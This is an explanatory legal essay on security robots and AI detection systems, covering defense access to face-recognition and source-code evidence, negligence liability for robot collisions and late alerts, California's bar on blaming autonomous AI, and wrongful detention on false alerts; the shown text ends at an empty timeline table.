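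The Appellate Division, a New Jersey appeals court, ordered prosecutors to produce the other 11 items. The court thought the software's reliability mattered even if jurors never heard about the match, because if the software had picked the wrong man, the employees were choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. The other candidates might also include the real robber. The New York police had run the search at New Jersey's request, so the court rejected the argument that they were outside the prosecution's team. Because the technology was new and untested in the state's courts, the prosecution had to obtain the material and could not leave Arteaga to subpoena it.

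No reported case seems to apply this reasoning to a security robot. If a guard company saves a video for its own reasons and police collect it later, *Robertson* is the closer comparison. If officers ask the company to search its robots' footage for someone matching a description, as police in DeKalb County reportedly did, the defense can argue that the company was doing the same job as the New York detective. Live police access also helps the defense, because records of which officer watched or steered the robot are likely to be in the department's own files. The defense would probably still have to subpoena the maker's validation tests.

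Arteaga never got the material. Prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty to go home to his children. The ruling may have helped others, since a fellow prisoner who was being released thanked Arteaga and said the ruling was the reason. But the public defender's office said prosecutors elsewhere in the state were still telling defense lawyers to get the records themselves.

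### Trade secrets and protective orders

A maker that receives a subpoena for source code will probably reply that the code is a trade secret. The fullest answer to that objection is in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police in Jersey City had seen two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The DNA program TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that officers found along his escape route. His lawyers asked for the source code and development records to challenge the program's reliability before trial.

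TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, said competitors could profit from the code. Its co-founder added that the program had about 170,000 lines and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company offered a supervised, video-recorded inspection, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The defense proposed that the company supply a separate computer on which the defense's expert could run software and take screenshots. Competitors' staff would not be allowed to see the code, and anything filed with the court would be sealed.

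The Appellate Division ordered access under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. The judges reasoned that published studies could show that TrueAllele's method worked in general, but not that its code carried out the method correctly. They also pointed to earlier reviews that had found errors in the code of other forensic programs, including a breath-test machine used in New Jersey. One company they mentioned, STRmix (2021), replied that some briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly. According to Criminal Legal News, the court wanted an order with "teeth" and suggested penalties including criminal contempt and suspension of a lawyer's license.

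Under *Pickett*, a defendant must first show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific it is, whether a protective order can protect the company, and anything else particular to the case.

Source code may be less useful for a face match than it was for TrueAllele, because reading it will not show why the software gave a particular score. The defense would probably learn more by running the software on new pictures from the same garage. If the judge will order only one of these, the defense lawyer should usually ask for the test.

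### The New Jersey ruling of 2026

On June 24, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed *Arteaga* in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had run a face search on an Instagram photograph. The prosecution turned over results from what looked like two searches. One ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, while the other put five different pictures of him in the top five places. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce the same 13 items as in *Arteaga*.

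The justices unanimously refused to make that list an automatic entitlement. Prosecutors must disclose which face recognition tools they used and how they used them, even if they don't plan to mention the search at trial. The court expects this to be the minimum in most cases. Prosecutors do not have to disclose source code or other proprietary information until the defendant shows a particularized need. Miles's lawyer had said he did not know whether the code would help. If prosecutors fail to produce what the court ordered, the trial judge chooses the remedy.

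*Miles* seems a sensible compromise for searches that police run or request, since the basic records are easy to produce and often show whether a deeper inquiry is worthwhile. But it does not clearly cover matches made by private security robots. In the garage case, a private company's software made the match before police arrived, so a prosecutor could argue that the state never used face recognition. The defense would answer that the state adopted the match when it charged the man.

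A California law in force since January 2026 requires police agencies to keep the first draft of any report an officer writes with AI, and a record of any video or audio the AI used. A defense lawyer could then check whether the robot's video supports the report. The law does not apply to a guard company's incident reports.

### Treating the machine more like a witness

Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that a machine's output, like a person's testimony, can depend on the credibility of its source. The output may be ambiguous, based on a faulty analysis, or false because of how someone designed the machine. She would therefore give defendants more ways to test it, by letting them run the software before trial with different inputs and, where necessary, examine its code.

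Federal prosecutors must hand over a witness's earlier statements, and she would also extend this rule to computer output. In the garage robot's case, prosecutors would have to disclose every search that anyone ran on the attacker's face, including those that named someone else. In one murder case she describes, a district attorney tried different DNA systems until one included the suspect. But at least two federal appeals courts have refused to treat computer output as a "statement" under the existing law.

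Roth's most ambitious claim is that a machine can sometimes be a "witness" under the Confrontation Clause. Since nobody can usefully question a machine in court, she would allow other tests, such as getting written answers from its programmers or having a defense expert present when police run it. Welton (2024) likewise disputes judges' claims that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. The main difficulty is that *Crawford* describes testimony as a "solemn declaration", and a machine does not understand that it is accusing anyone. Roth accepts that lawyers struggle to persuade courts on this point.

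Coleman (2026) objects in *Human Confrontation* that access to the machine is not enough. He argues that a defendant has a dignitary interest in facing a human accuser, so prosecutors should have to call someone closely connected with the system or lose the evidence. The maker's engineer might qualify, but a guard who only read the screen probably would not. Coleman's rule would at least put a responsible person in the courtroom, but a chance to test the software would help the detained man more than an engineer who cannot explain the score. Legislatures could adopt Roth's disclosure rules without settling whether a machine is a witness.

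Roth also mentions robots like the one in the garage. Expert-evidence rules would presumably not cover the ordinary observations of a "poorly programmed robot security guard", so she suggests a general accuracy requirement. That requirement would cover labels such as "person down", which proposed Rule 707 may not cover.

*AI in the Courtroom* (Gless, 2020) compares how American and European criminal procedure treat evidence from systems such as drowsy-driver detectors. In a German trial, the judge must investigate the facts, often appoints an expert, and can consider out-of-court statements more freely than an American judge. But American defendants have stronger tools for challenging the other side's evidence. Gless suggests combining the two approaches by admitting out-of-court machine evidence under specific conditions and letting both sides test it.

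In the garage case, this could mean that the court admits the match without a live witness once both sides' experts have examined the software. But an American legislature might make such evidence easier to admit without paying for the testing. A defendant who could not afford an expert would then be worse off than under current law, because an American judge has no duty to investigate on the defendant's behalf.

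### The three records that would help most

The event log is the only record likely to clear the detained man outright. If the robot read his license plate as he drove in at 22:17, the log would show that he arrived three minutes after the assault. A plate that is not on a watchlist triggers no alert, so his lawyer has to ask for the full log, not just the alerts.

The second record is the candidate list. If the defendant scored 0.86 and another man on the watchlist scored 0.85, the software barely distinguished them, and the defense has another suspect to investigate. The third is the native video of the assault, with the frame the software used for the match. Jurors could compare the attacker's height and clothes with those of the man the guard detained, and an expert could rerun the search.

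The video is the record most likely to be missing, because the robot overwrites it long before the maker may delete the audit logs. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Bad faith would be very hard to show if the guard company's system overwrote the video before any officer asked for it. In *Robertson*, workers routinely erased the breath-test machine's data when recalibrating the machine, and the driver's conviction stood.

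The loss of the robot's original video may help the prosecutor. If the prosecution did not destroy it in bad faith, Federal Rule of Evidence 1004 allows other proof of what it showed, including a guard's memory of watching it. The defense can cross-examine the guard but can no longer play the video to show jurors that the guard is wrong.

State law sometimes gives defendants more protection. In Arizona, if the state let evidence disappear that might have helped clear the defendant, the judge can tell jurors they may assume it would have hurt the prosecution. The defendant doesn't have to prove bad faith. Elsewhere, the man's lawyer may have only the candidate list and the log, and should ask the judge at the first hearing to order that both be preserved.

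## Liability for a collision or a missed emergency

The event log that could clear the detained man of the assault can also help determine who compensates the assault victim and the bystander, who were also hurt in the garage. They would probably sue the owner and the guard company for negligence, and might add a defect claim against the maker. No American court appears to have published a ruling on a negligence claim over a security robot, so most of the rules below come from cases about human guards, parking garages and police.

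### What each claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The robot's records bear on each of them.

| Element | Bystander with the broken wrist | Victim of the late alert | Records that would help prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company ran a heavy machine among pedestrians | The company had a reason to protect visitors from crime | Patrol orders, earlier alerts and incident reports |
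| Breach | Someone's carelessness let the robot hit a person | Someone set the threshold too high or ignored a warning | Speed and obstacle readings; threshold history |
| Causation | The robot's contact caused the fall | An earlier alert would have reduced the injury | Motor and position data; alert and response times |
| Damage | $120,000 | $600,000 | Video of the fall, and of how long the victim lay there, alongside medical records |

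A bystander hit by a robot can easily establish a duty of care, because anyone who moves a heavy machine through a public space must take reasonable care not to hit people. This is harder for an assault victim, who needs one of the exceptions described below because American law doesn't generally require one person to protect another from a criminal.

A bystander who sues over a collision must identify something a person did wrong, such as sending the robot down a crowded walkway or ignoring earlier near misses, because the collision alone does not prove a breach of duty. The guard company's best defense is a record of ordinary care, including brake inspections, test runs at the site and a prompt response to every fault report.

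Proving causation may be the victim's biggest problem. He was already on the ground at 22:14, so an alert at that moment could not have prevented the blows that knocked him down. A doctor would have to say how the five-minute delay affected his injuries. The delay could account for most of the $600,000 if he was bleeding inside the skull, but it probably made little difference if he had a broken jaw.

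In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex with a long history of crime. The California Supreme Court ruled against her on causation because she could not show that daytime guards or working gates would probably have prevented the attack. A robot's log gives a claimant better evidence than she had. If the log shows that guards usually arrive within two minutes of an alert, the victim of an attack the robot missed can show roughly when help would have reached him.

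The bystander's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate the award. In most states, if a jury put 20% of the fault on the bystander for walking backward while filming the robot, the award would fall from $120,000 to $96,000. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, the same finding would normally leave the bystander with nothing.

### The Stanford Shopping Center collision

The best-known injury by a security robot happened on July 7, 2016, when a K5 and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, he fell face down, and the robot "did not stop and it kept moving forward", running over his right foot. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports that she told a local television station she had stood in front of the robot and tried to push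 it back. The boy's foot swelled but was not broken.

Knightscope gave a different account in a statement reproduced in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). It said the boy left his guardians at about 2:39 p.m. and ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backward into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. The robot resumed its patrol once his guardians had picked him up and the path was clear. The company accepted that he had a scrape and a bruise with minor swelling, and apologized for a "freakish accident".

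The accounts agree that the robot and the boy made contact, but conflict over whether the robot then stopped or continued over his foot. Knightscope relied on the robot's video and on the lack of any motor fault or vibration alert in the robot's data.

The lack of an alert is weak evidence unless rolling over a toddler's foot would have triggered one. A machine weighing 300 pounds or more might cross something that small without straining its motors. An expert could test this by driving the same robot, with the same software, over a model foot. The video may also be inconclusive. Teng told KTVU that the cameras might not have captured everything, and cameras mounted high on a five-foot machine could easily miss a small child against its base.

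The robot probably held better evidence. Knightscope's *Form 1-K/A Annual Report* for 2016 lists wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels turn, among the sensors its robots used to navigate. Knightscope's public statement doesn't mention these readings, but if the company saved them, they should show to within a fraction of a second whether the robot stopped.

Teng also said that a mall guard had told her a robot hurt another child days earlier. Business Insider's *A real-life robocop patrolling Silicon Valley allegedly ran over a child* (2016) reported that it was the same robot. Knightscope said its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. If the guard was right, the earlier injury would be the family's most valuable evidence against the mall and its security contractor, because it would show that someone on site knew of the danger and left the robot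 on patrol. The family could probably use the guard's remark as evidence against his employer in federal court, since he was speaking about his own job, but California's state courts have a narrower rule.

Knightscope could argue that the boy caused the collision, but not that he was careless, because California courts treat children under five as incapable of negligence. It could still blame the parents for letting him run off.

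No lawsuit over the collision appears in the public record, and no court seems to have decided who was right. Knightscope's annual report said that, as of April 2017, the company was not involved in any litigation and knew of none threatened. That does not rule out a private settlement or a claim against the mall alone. California pauses its two-year limit for injury claims until a child turns 18, so the boy could in principle sue a private company until about 2035, though the encoder readings will almost certainly be gone by then.

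The mall took its robots off patrol while it investigated, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Five months later, Knightscope warned investors in its *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2016) that it had little experience of running robots in crowds and that more contact with people "may lead to collisions, possible liability and negative publicity". The warning doesn't show what Knightscope knew before the Stanford collision, but anyone hit by one of its robots after the warning can use it to show that the company foresaw the risk.

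### Later collisions

No later collision between a security robot and a person appears to have led to a reported judgment. Delivery robots are the closest comparison, since they also steer themselves among pedestrians while staff monitor them remotely.

Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing for negligence and product liability after a Starship Technologies delivery robot allegedly knocked her down in September 2023, when she was 73. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), she alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed into her leg as she tried to walk behind it. Her allegations have not yet been proved.

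Her complaint also names an unidentified remote operator and alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Pleading both makes sense when the company holds the records that would show which is true. Arizona law requires an agent to monitor a delivery robot and be able to take control of it, so a failure to monitor would support her claim. Someone hit by a security robot couldn't rely on that statute, but could make a similar argument from the guard company's own rules for its operators.

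A robot can also injure people without touching them. In Tallinn, Estonia, on October 26, 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply before hitting it. As many as nine standing passengers fell and were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the misread signal on night lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights. In a negligence claim, the next question would be whether anyone had tested the robot at that junction after dark.

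The bus company also alleged that the robot had left the scene before police arrived. Starship replied that, according to its data, the robot moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. As at Stanford, the company defending itself held the data that could settle the dispute.

Injured people sometimes pursue the site's owner or operator before the robot's maker. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a Chinese museum, knocking out four teeth, and that her family settled with the museum operator. The site owner is easier to identify than the company that wrote the software, and usually has insurance for injuries to visitors.

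### When an owner must guard against crime

The assault victim's claim needs a different legal basis because a person hurt him and the robot merely reported the assault late. His claim against the owner would start from section 344 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many courts follow. Under that section, a business that opens its premises to the public must take reasonable care to discover that third parties are harming visitors, or are likely to, and to warn visitors or otherwise protect them.

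The owner does not guarantee anyone's safety. Courts consider how foreseeable the crime was and how burdensome the precaution would have been. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that an owner will rarely have to hire guards unless similar crimes have already happened on the property. It applied similar reasoning in *Sharon P. v. Arman, Ltd.* (1999), where a man had sexually assaulted a tenant's employee in an underground garage. The court accepted that working cameras and regular patrols might have reduced the risk, but held that the owner had no duty to provide them without similar earlier incidents or other warning signs. Courts in other states are more willing to find a duty based on the character of the neighborhood or the layout of the building.

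A patrol robot makes it harder for an owner to argue that a crime was unforeseeable. If the garage robot had reported 30 people trying car doors in three months, the victim could use those alerts to show that the owner knew about prowlers. But a California court might not consider thefts from cars similar enough to an assault, so a few alerts about fights would help the victim much more.

The duty is broader once a crime is under way. In *Morris v. De La Torre* (2005), restaurant workers watched an attack in the parking lot without calling 911. The California Supreme Court held that the restaurant owed its customer a duty to take simple steps such as calling, even if it had no reason to expect the attack. On that reasoning, a guard who sees "person down" on a screen and does nothing would expose the employer to a serious risk of liability.

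In the garage case, no human saw anything until 22:19. A detection score of 0.62 stored in a computer is not knowledge in the ordinary sense, as the owner would argue. The victim would reply that section 344 also covers a careless failure to discover what is happening, and that the owner had a machine capable of detecting him but allowed someone to set it so that it alerted nobody. No court seems to have ruled on this argument in a case involving a detection score.

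### Taking on a protective service

The guard company doesn't own the garage, so the victim's claim against it would rest on section 324A of the same *Restatement*. Someone who agrees to provide a service for another, and should recognize that it is needed to protect third parties, must perform it with reasonable care. If a third party is physically hurt because of a careless performance, the provider is liable in any of these situations:

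- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

The second situation fits well if the owner had a duty under section 344 and hired the guard company to carry it out. The third would fit if the owner had dismissed a night guard because the company promised that the robot would notice emergencies. The first is harder to show because many courts compare the risk with what it would have been without the service. When a robot fails to report an assault, the victim is usually no worse off than in a garage with no robot.

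In *Feld v. Merriam* (1984), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a landlord has no general duty to protect tenants from crime, but that one who offers a security program must run it with reasonable care. The case arose after armed men abducted a couple from the garage of their apartment complex. Tenants can expect only the protection that the program offers, so an owner who advertises "a patrol robot on weekday nights" has not promised one on Sunday.

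Makers and guard companies will therefore stress how little they promised. In a 2015 interview quoted by Business Insider, a Knightscope executive described the K5 as "observing and reporting only". This is a good defense to a claim that the robot should have stopped an attacker, but not to a claim that it failed to report him.

### Huntington Park, 2019

These claims can be hard even when the failure is obvious, as with a police robot in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles. The city's police department had rented a K5, named it HP RoboCop and put it in Salt Lake Park with "POLICE" written on its body. When a fight broke out in the parking lot, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button repeatedly.

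NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that a security robot told a woman trying to report a fight to "step out of the way". She crouched so that the camera could see her face, but nobody answered, and a man with her called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away another woman with a bleeding cut on her head. The robot continued on its route, telling visitors to keep the park clean.

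The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said the button was not yet connected to his department and that the calls went to Knightscope. Only Knightscope could watch the live video. The department had put up no signs explaining what the robot did, because it did not want to advertise features that were not ready.

Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) is hard to reconcile with this. It said park visitors could "immediately reach the Police Department's dispatchers" by pressing the button. It also reproduced a police analysis that described the robot as "operating at full capacity" between June and December 2019, which includes the time of the fight. The department may have connected the button later that year, but the analysis makes no exception for the earlier months. A claimant's lawyer would ask for the call records, which should show where each call went.

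Section 344 fits the park poorly because it covers land that someone opens to the public for business. If the same thing had happened at a shopping mall, the injured woman could have argued that the button press alerted the mall's security system to a fight in progress, and that *Morris* required somebody to call for help.

Section 324A fits Knightscope better, since the company had agreed to receive the calls. But the woman would struggle to show that any of the section's three situations applied. The city probably had no duty to protect her from other visitors, so there was no such duty for Knightscope to take over. Guebara relied on the robot, but she was neither the client nor the person who was hurt. The best argument is increased risk, because a button that doesn't bring help makes people less safe if it delays a call to 911.

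Guebara's experience supports that argument. NBC also quoted a concession worker who said people felt secure around the robot and "can leave their kids". Knightscope's executive vice president told the network that public uncertainty about the robot's abilities helps it deter crime. A jury might find it unfair for a company to benefit from people overestimating the robot and then blame them for relying on it.

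The claim would probably fail on causation anyway. Nobody has reported how much time Guebara lost at the button, or whether the woman had already been cut when Guebara first pressed it. No lawsuit over the incident appears in the public record. The case would have been much stronger if the woman had been in cardiac arrest and Guebara had lost two minutes at the button.

### When the robot belongs to a public body

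A city has defenses that a mall lacks. In most American states, police owe their duty to the public as a whole rather than to any particular person, so a crime victim usually cannot sue them for failing to help. Victims usually have no constitutional claim either, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Due Process Clause does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence.

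California codifies the rule in Government Code section 845, under which neither a public entity nor its employees are liable for failing to provide police protection, or enough of it. A city would argue that a police robot whose emergency button was not connected is a case of insufficient police protection, and it would probably win. The immunity does not cover independent contractors, so Knightscope could not have used it to defend a claim over the Huntington Park incident.

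An exception may apply when officials make a promise to a particular person. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman in New York State called 911 about a burglar and was told police would come right away. The call taker wrote down the wrong address, and the burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld a judgment against the authorities because she had relied on the assurance. Guebara got no such assurance, but a claimant could cite *De Long* if a police dispatcher answered a robot's call button and said "stay there, officers are coming".

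Collisions are different because the claimant alleges that the public body caused the harm. In California, a city is generally liable when an employee negligently injures someone at work, for example by steering a robot into a pedestrian. If no employee made a mistake at the time of the collision, the claimant may still argue that the robot was public property in a dangerous condition, since the statute covers personal property as well as land. Either way, an injured person normally has to file a written claim with the city within six months, long before the ordinary two-year limit.

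English law similarly distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer fell on a 76-year-old passer-by, and the UK Supreme Court held the police liable. It also confirmed that police usually owe no duty to protect people from harm by others. A bystander knocked over by a police robot could therefore rely on *Robinson*, unlike the victim of a missed alert.

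### Why the robot is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If this rule covered robots, it would help claimants. They would only have to show that the robot acted in a way no careful guard would, without finding out who had programmed or supervised it badly.

The rule does not cover the robot because an employee has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so the garage robot is legally more like a guard's car than a guard.

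Claimants look for an individual whose mistake the company is liable for. This could be the remote operator who dismissed a detection, the guard who ignored an alert or the manager who chose the threshold. They can also sue the company for its own failures, such as inadequate testing or having one operator watch too many robots.

An owner can still be liable after hiring a contractor. In California and several other states, an owner's duty to keep premises reasonably safe is "nondelegable", so the owner remains liable if the contractor performs it carelessly. The garage owner could be liable for the guard company's mistakes even if it made none itself.

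In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors in a federal court in California, alleging that one of its self-driving cars had itself driven negligently when it swerved into his lane. GM did not dispute that the car had to be driven with reasonable care, but denied that it had driven badly. The two sides settled, so the court never decided whether a machine's driving can be negligent apart from any human mistake. Judging the machine's own conduct is attractive for a robot that replaces a guard, because the injured person would not need to understand its software. But it would be close to making the company pay for every error, a change judges may prefer to leave to legislatures.

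### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a company sued in California cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The definition of AI includes machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that affect physical surroundings, so the section should cover a robot that works out its own path around pedestrians.

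The maker and the guard company clearly fall within those words. It is less certain that the owner does. An owner who opens the console every night uses the robot, but one who only lets the guard company bring it into the garage could argue that they do not.

A defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others, but cannot argue that nobody is responsible because the software chose the route. In the garage case, the guard company could argue that the bystander stepped backward into the robot, or that the maker had changed the braking software without telling anyone.

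Legislators and businesses disagreed about whether the law changed anything. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the barred argument a "theoretical defense" that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably fail. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements after the chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

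TechNet, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill risked creating strict liability, meaning liability even without carelessness. It later joined the California Chamber of Commerce in warning that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The version the two committees analyzed seems to have had no clause preserving other defenses. The final law has one, which lists the three subjects the opponents had raised: causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

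Given that clause, the fear of strict liability looks exaggerated. The law firm Baker Botts also reads the statute as removing one argument and leaving the ordinary rules in place. It advises companies to keep test results, monitoring logs and records of human oversight, since defendants now need them.

The guard company's expert might testify that nobody could have predicted the robot's sudden turn toward the bystander. The statute allows evidence about foreseeability, but this testimony is hard to distinguish from a claim that the AI acted alone. The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis that described the bill as an attempt to rule out the claim that an AI had "acted unforeseeably". The final wording suggests otherwise, and a judge would probably admit the testimony while telling jurors that the robot's autonomy is no excuse. No appellate court appears to have ruled on the question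 yet.

### Was a threshold of 0.70 careless?

The victim's claim of breach comes down to the alert threshold. Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to think about such choices in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. He reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

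B < P × L

Suppose that lowering the garage threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 would cause four extra false alerts a night, each costing $15 in guard time. The burden is 4 × $15 × 365, or $21,900 a year. Suppose it would also remove a 5% yearly chance of a $600,000 loss. The expected saving is 0.05 × $600,000, or $30,000 a year. The precaution costs less than it saves, so on these figures leaving the threshold at 0.70 was negligent.

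The margin is thin, and fairly small changes reverse the result.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly burden | Yearly saving | Was 0.70 negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21,900 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Six extra false alerts a night, not four | $32,850 | $30,000 | No |
| A 3% yearly chance, not 5% | $21,900 | $18,000 | No |
| An earlier alert prevents only half the loss | $21,900 | $15,000 | No |

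The last row is the most difficult for the victim because he was already on the ground when an earlier alert would have gone out. The break-even probability for the full loss is 3.65% a year, and nobody could distinguish that from 5% using one garage's records. An expert would need data from many sites, which the maker probably has and the guard company probably doesn't.

The calculation also omits some costs and benefits. More false alerts may lead guards to ignore real ones, which would raise the burden. A lower threshold would also catch falls and heart attacks, which would raise the saving. The guard company may also have had a cheaper option, such as sending alerts that scored between 0.60 and 0.70 to a remote analyst who could check the video in a few seconds. If that had cut the cost of each alert to $5, the yearly burden would have been only $7,300, and the company would have had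 trouble defending its choice.

Jurors rarely hear the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and lawyers use the figures to argue about the answer. The guard company is in a better position if it can produce a dated note explaining why it chose 0.70 than if it simply accepted the maker's default.

If the company lowers the threshold after the incident, the victim generally cannot use the change to prove negligence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 excludes later safety measures for that purpose, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. The victim may still use the change to show who controlled the setting, or that a lower threshold was feasible, if the company disputes the point in question.

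### Dividing the victim's $600,000

Suppose the jury treats the victim's injuries as a single loss and assigns 40% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the guard company, 15% to the owner and 15% to the maker. If the attacker has no money, the amount the victim collects depends on the state's rule for dividing liability.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any defendant, which may then seek contributions from the others. The last column assumes that the three companies cover the attacker's share in proportion to their own fault.

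| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 40% | $0 of the $240,000 owed | $0 |
| Guard company | 30% | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Owner | 15% | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Maker | 15% | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Victim receives | | $360,000 | $600,000 |

Many states use a mixture. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and wages, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $350,000 of the victim's loss were economic, he would collect all of that and 60% of the remaining $250,000, for a total of $500,000. His lawyer therefore has a reason to document future care and lost earnings in detail.

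Fault percentages can vary widely in cases about crime. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man was assaulted in the parking lot of a California bar. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. A similar split in the garage case would leave the victim with very little under several liability.

Some lawyers think it makes no sense to reduce a guard company's liability on the ground that the attacker was much more at fault, since the company's job was to protect people from attackers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* accepts this argument and would make a defendant who failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm liable for the attacker's share as well as its own. Under that rule, the guard company would owe up to 70% of the loss, or $420,000.

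Georgia, where Undaunted's robots patrol dozens of apartment complexes, has moved in the opposite direction. Under a 2025 law on negligent security claims, courts presume that a jury has divided fault unreasonably if it assigns less to the criminal than to the owner and security contractors combined. In the garage case, the attacker has 40% of the fault and the owner and security contractor together have 45%, so the victim would have to justify that division or risk losing the verdict.

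## Liability for false alarms, wrongful detention and force

The assault victim in the garage case was harmed because an alert came late, and the man whom the guard held for 40 minutes because someone acted on the software's wrong match. No reported American judgment seems to concern someone detained on a security robot's alert, and the best-documented false alarm came from a fixed camera. The rules below therefore come from cases about store detectives, casino guards and police officers.

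### Claims and defenses at each step

Several people may handle an alert before a guard stops anyone, and the claim that fits depends on what each of them did.

| Step | Claim that may fit | Usual defense |
|---|---|---|
| The robot flags the wrong person | Negligence, against whoever tested the software, set the threshold or built the watchlist | The company took reasonable care |
| A reviewer confirms the alert | Negligence | The reviewer compared the images properly |
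| A guard holds the person | False imprisonment | Shopkeeper's privilege or citizen's arrest |
| A guard accuses the person of a crime | Defamation | Good-faith report to police |
| Prosecutors charge the person | Malicious prosecution, against whoever instigated the charge | Probable cause |
| An officer stops or arrests the person | False arrest or a civil rights claim | Reasonable suspicion for a stop, probable cause for an arrest, qualified immunity |

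False imprisonment means intentionally confining someone without legal authority. A guard only has to intend to hold the person, so an honest mistake about the person's identity is no excuse unless a specific privilege applies. The claimant doesn't have to prove a physical injury, and the guard's employer is normally liable too.

False imprisonment requires complete confinement. A robot that stops in front of someone in an open garage hasn't confined him, because he can walk around it. But a remote operator who parks a 420-pound robot across the only door of a stairwell to keep someone inside may have imprisoned him, even if no one touched him.

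The shopkeeper's privilege, which most states recognize in some form, lets a merchant who reasonably suspects someone of stealing goods hold that person for a reasonable time to investigate. It would suit a robot at a store exit, but the guard in the garage would have to rely on the power of citizen's arrest, because nobody suspected the man of taking merchandise.

That power is narrower than a police officer's. In California, a private person may arrest someone for a felony he did not witness only if the felony occurred and he has reasonable cause to believe that the person arrested committed it. A guard who arrests someone because the robot reported an assault that never happened therefore lacks the defense that a police officer would have for reasonably believing the report. English law has a similar rule for serious offenses, and also requires that it was not practicable for a constable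 to make the arrest.

Falsely telling police that a man committed an assault is defamatory, but most states protect reports made in good faith. California protected even deliberate lies to police until 2021, when its statute began excluding reports made by people who know they are false or recklessly disregard whether they are true. A guard is protected if he tells a dispatcher "possible face match, not confirmed," but not if he says "this is the man who did it" after a supervisor has canceled the alert. An accusation over the robot's loudspeaker would be harder to defend, because passers-by have no need to hear it.

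Someone who only gives police information is not usually liable for false imprisonment if the officers independently decide to arrest someone. Malicious prosecution is even harder to prove. The claimant must show that the prosecution ended in his favor, that there was no probable cause, and that the person who instigated it acted with malice. The prosecutor's independent decision to bring charges often defeats the claim, unless the guard company hid something important, such as a low match score.

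A claimant can bring a negligence claim against people they never met, including the remote reviewer and the manager who chose the alarm threshold. But many states restrict damages for emotional distress when the claimant has no physical injury, and distress is most of the harm a short detention causes.

### Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Gun Detect, a program made by the Virginia company Omnilert to detect firearms in surveillance video. The program put the probability that Allen had a gun at 90%, according to the lawsuit described by Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?* Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on.

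The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
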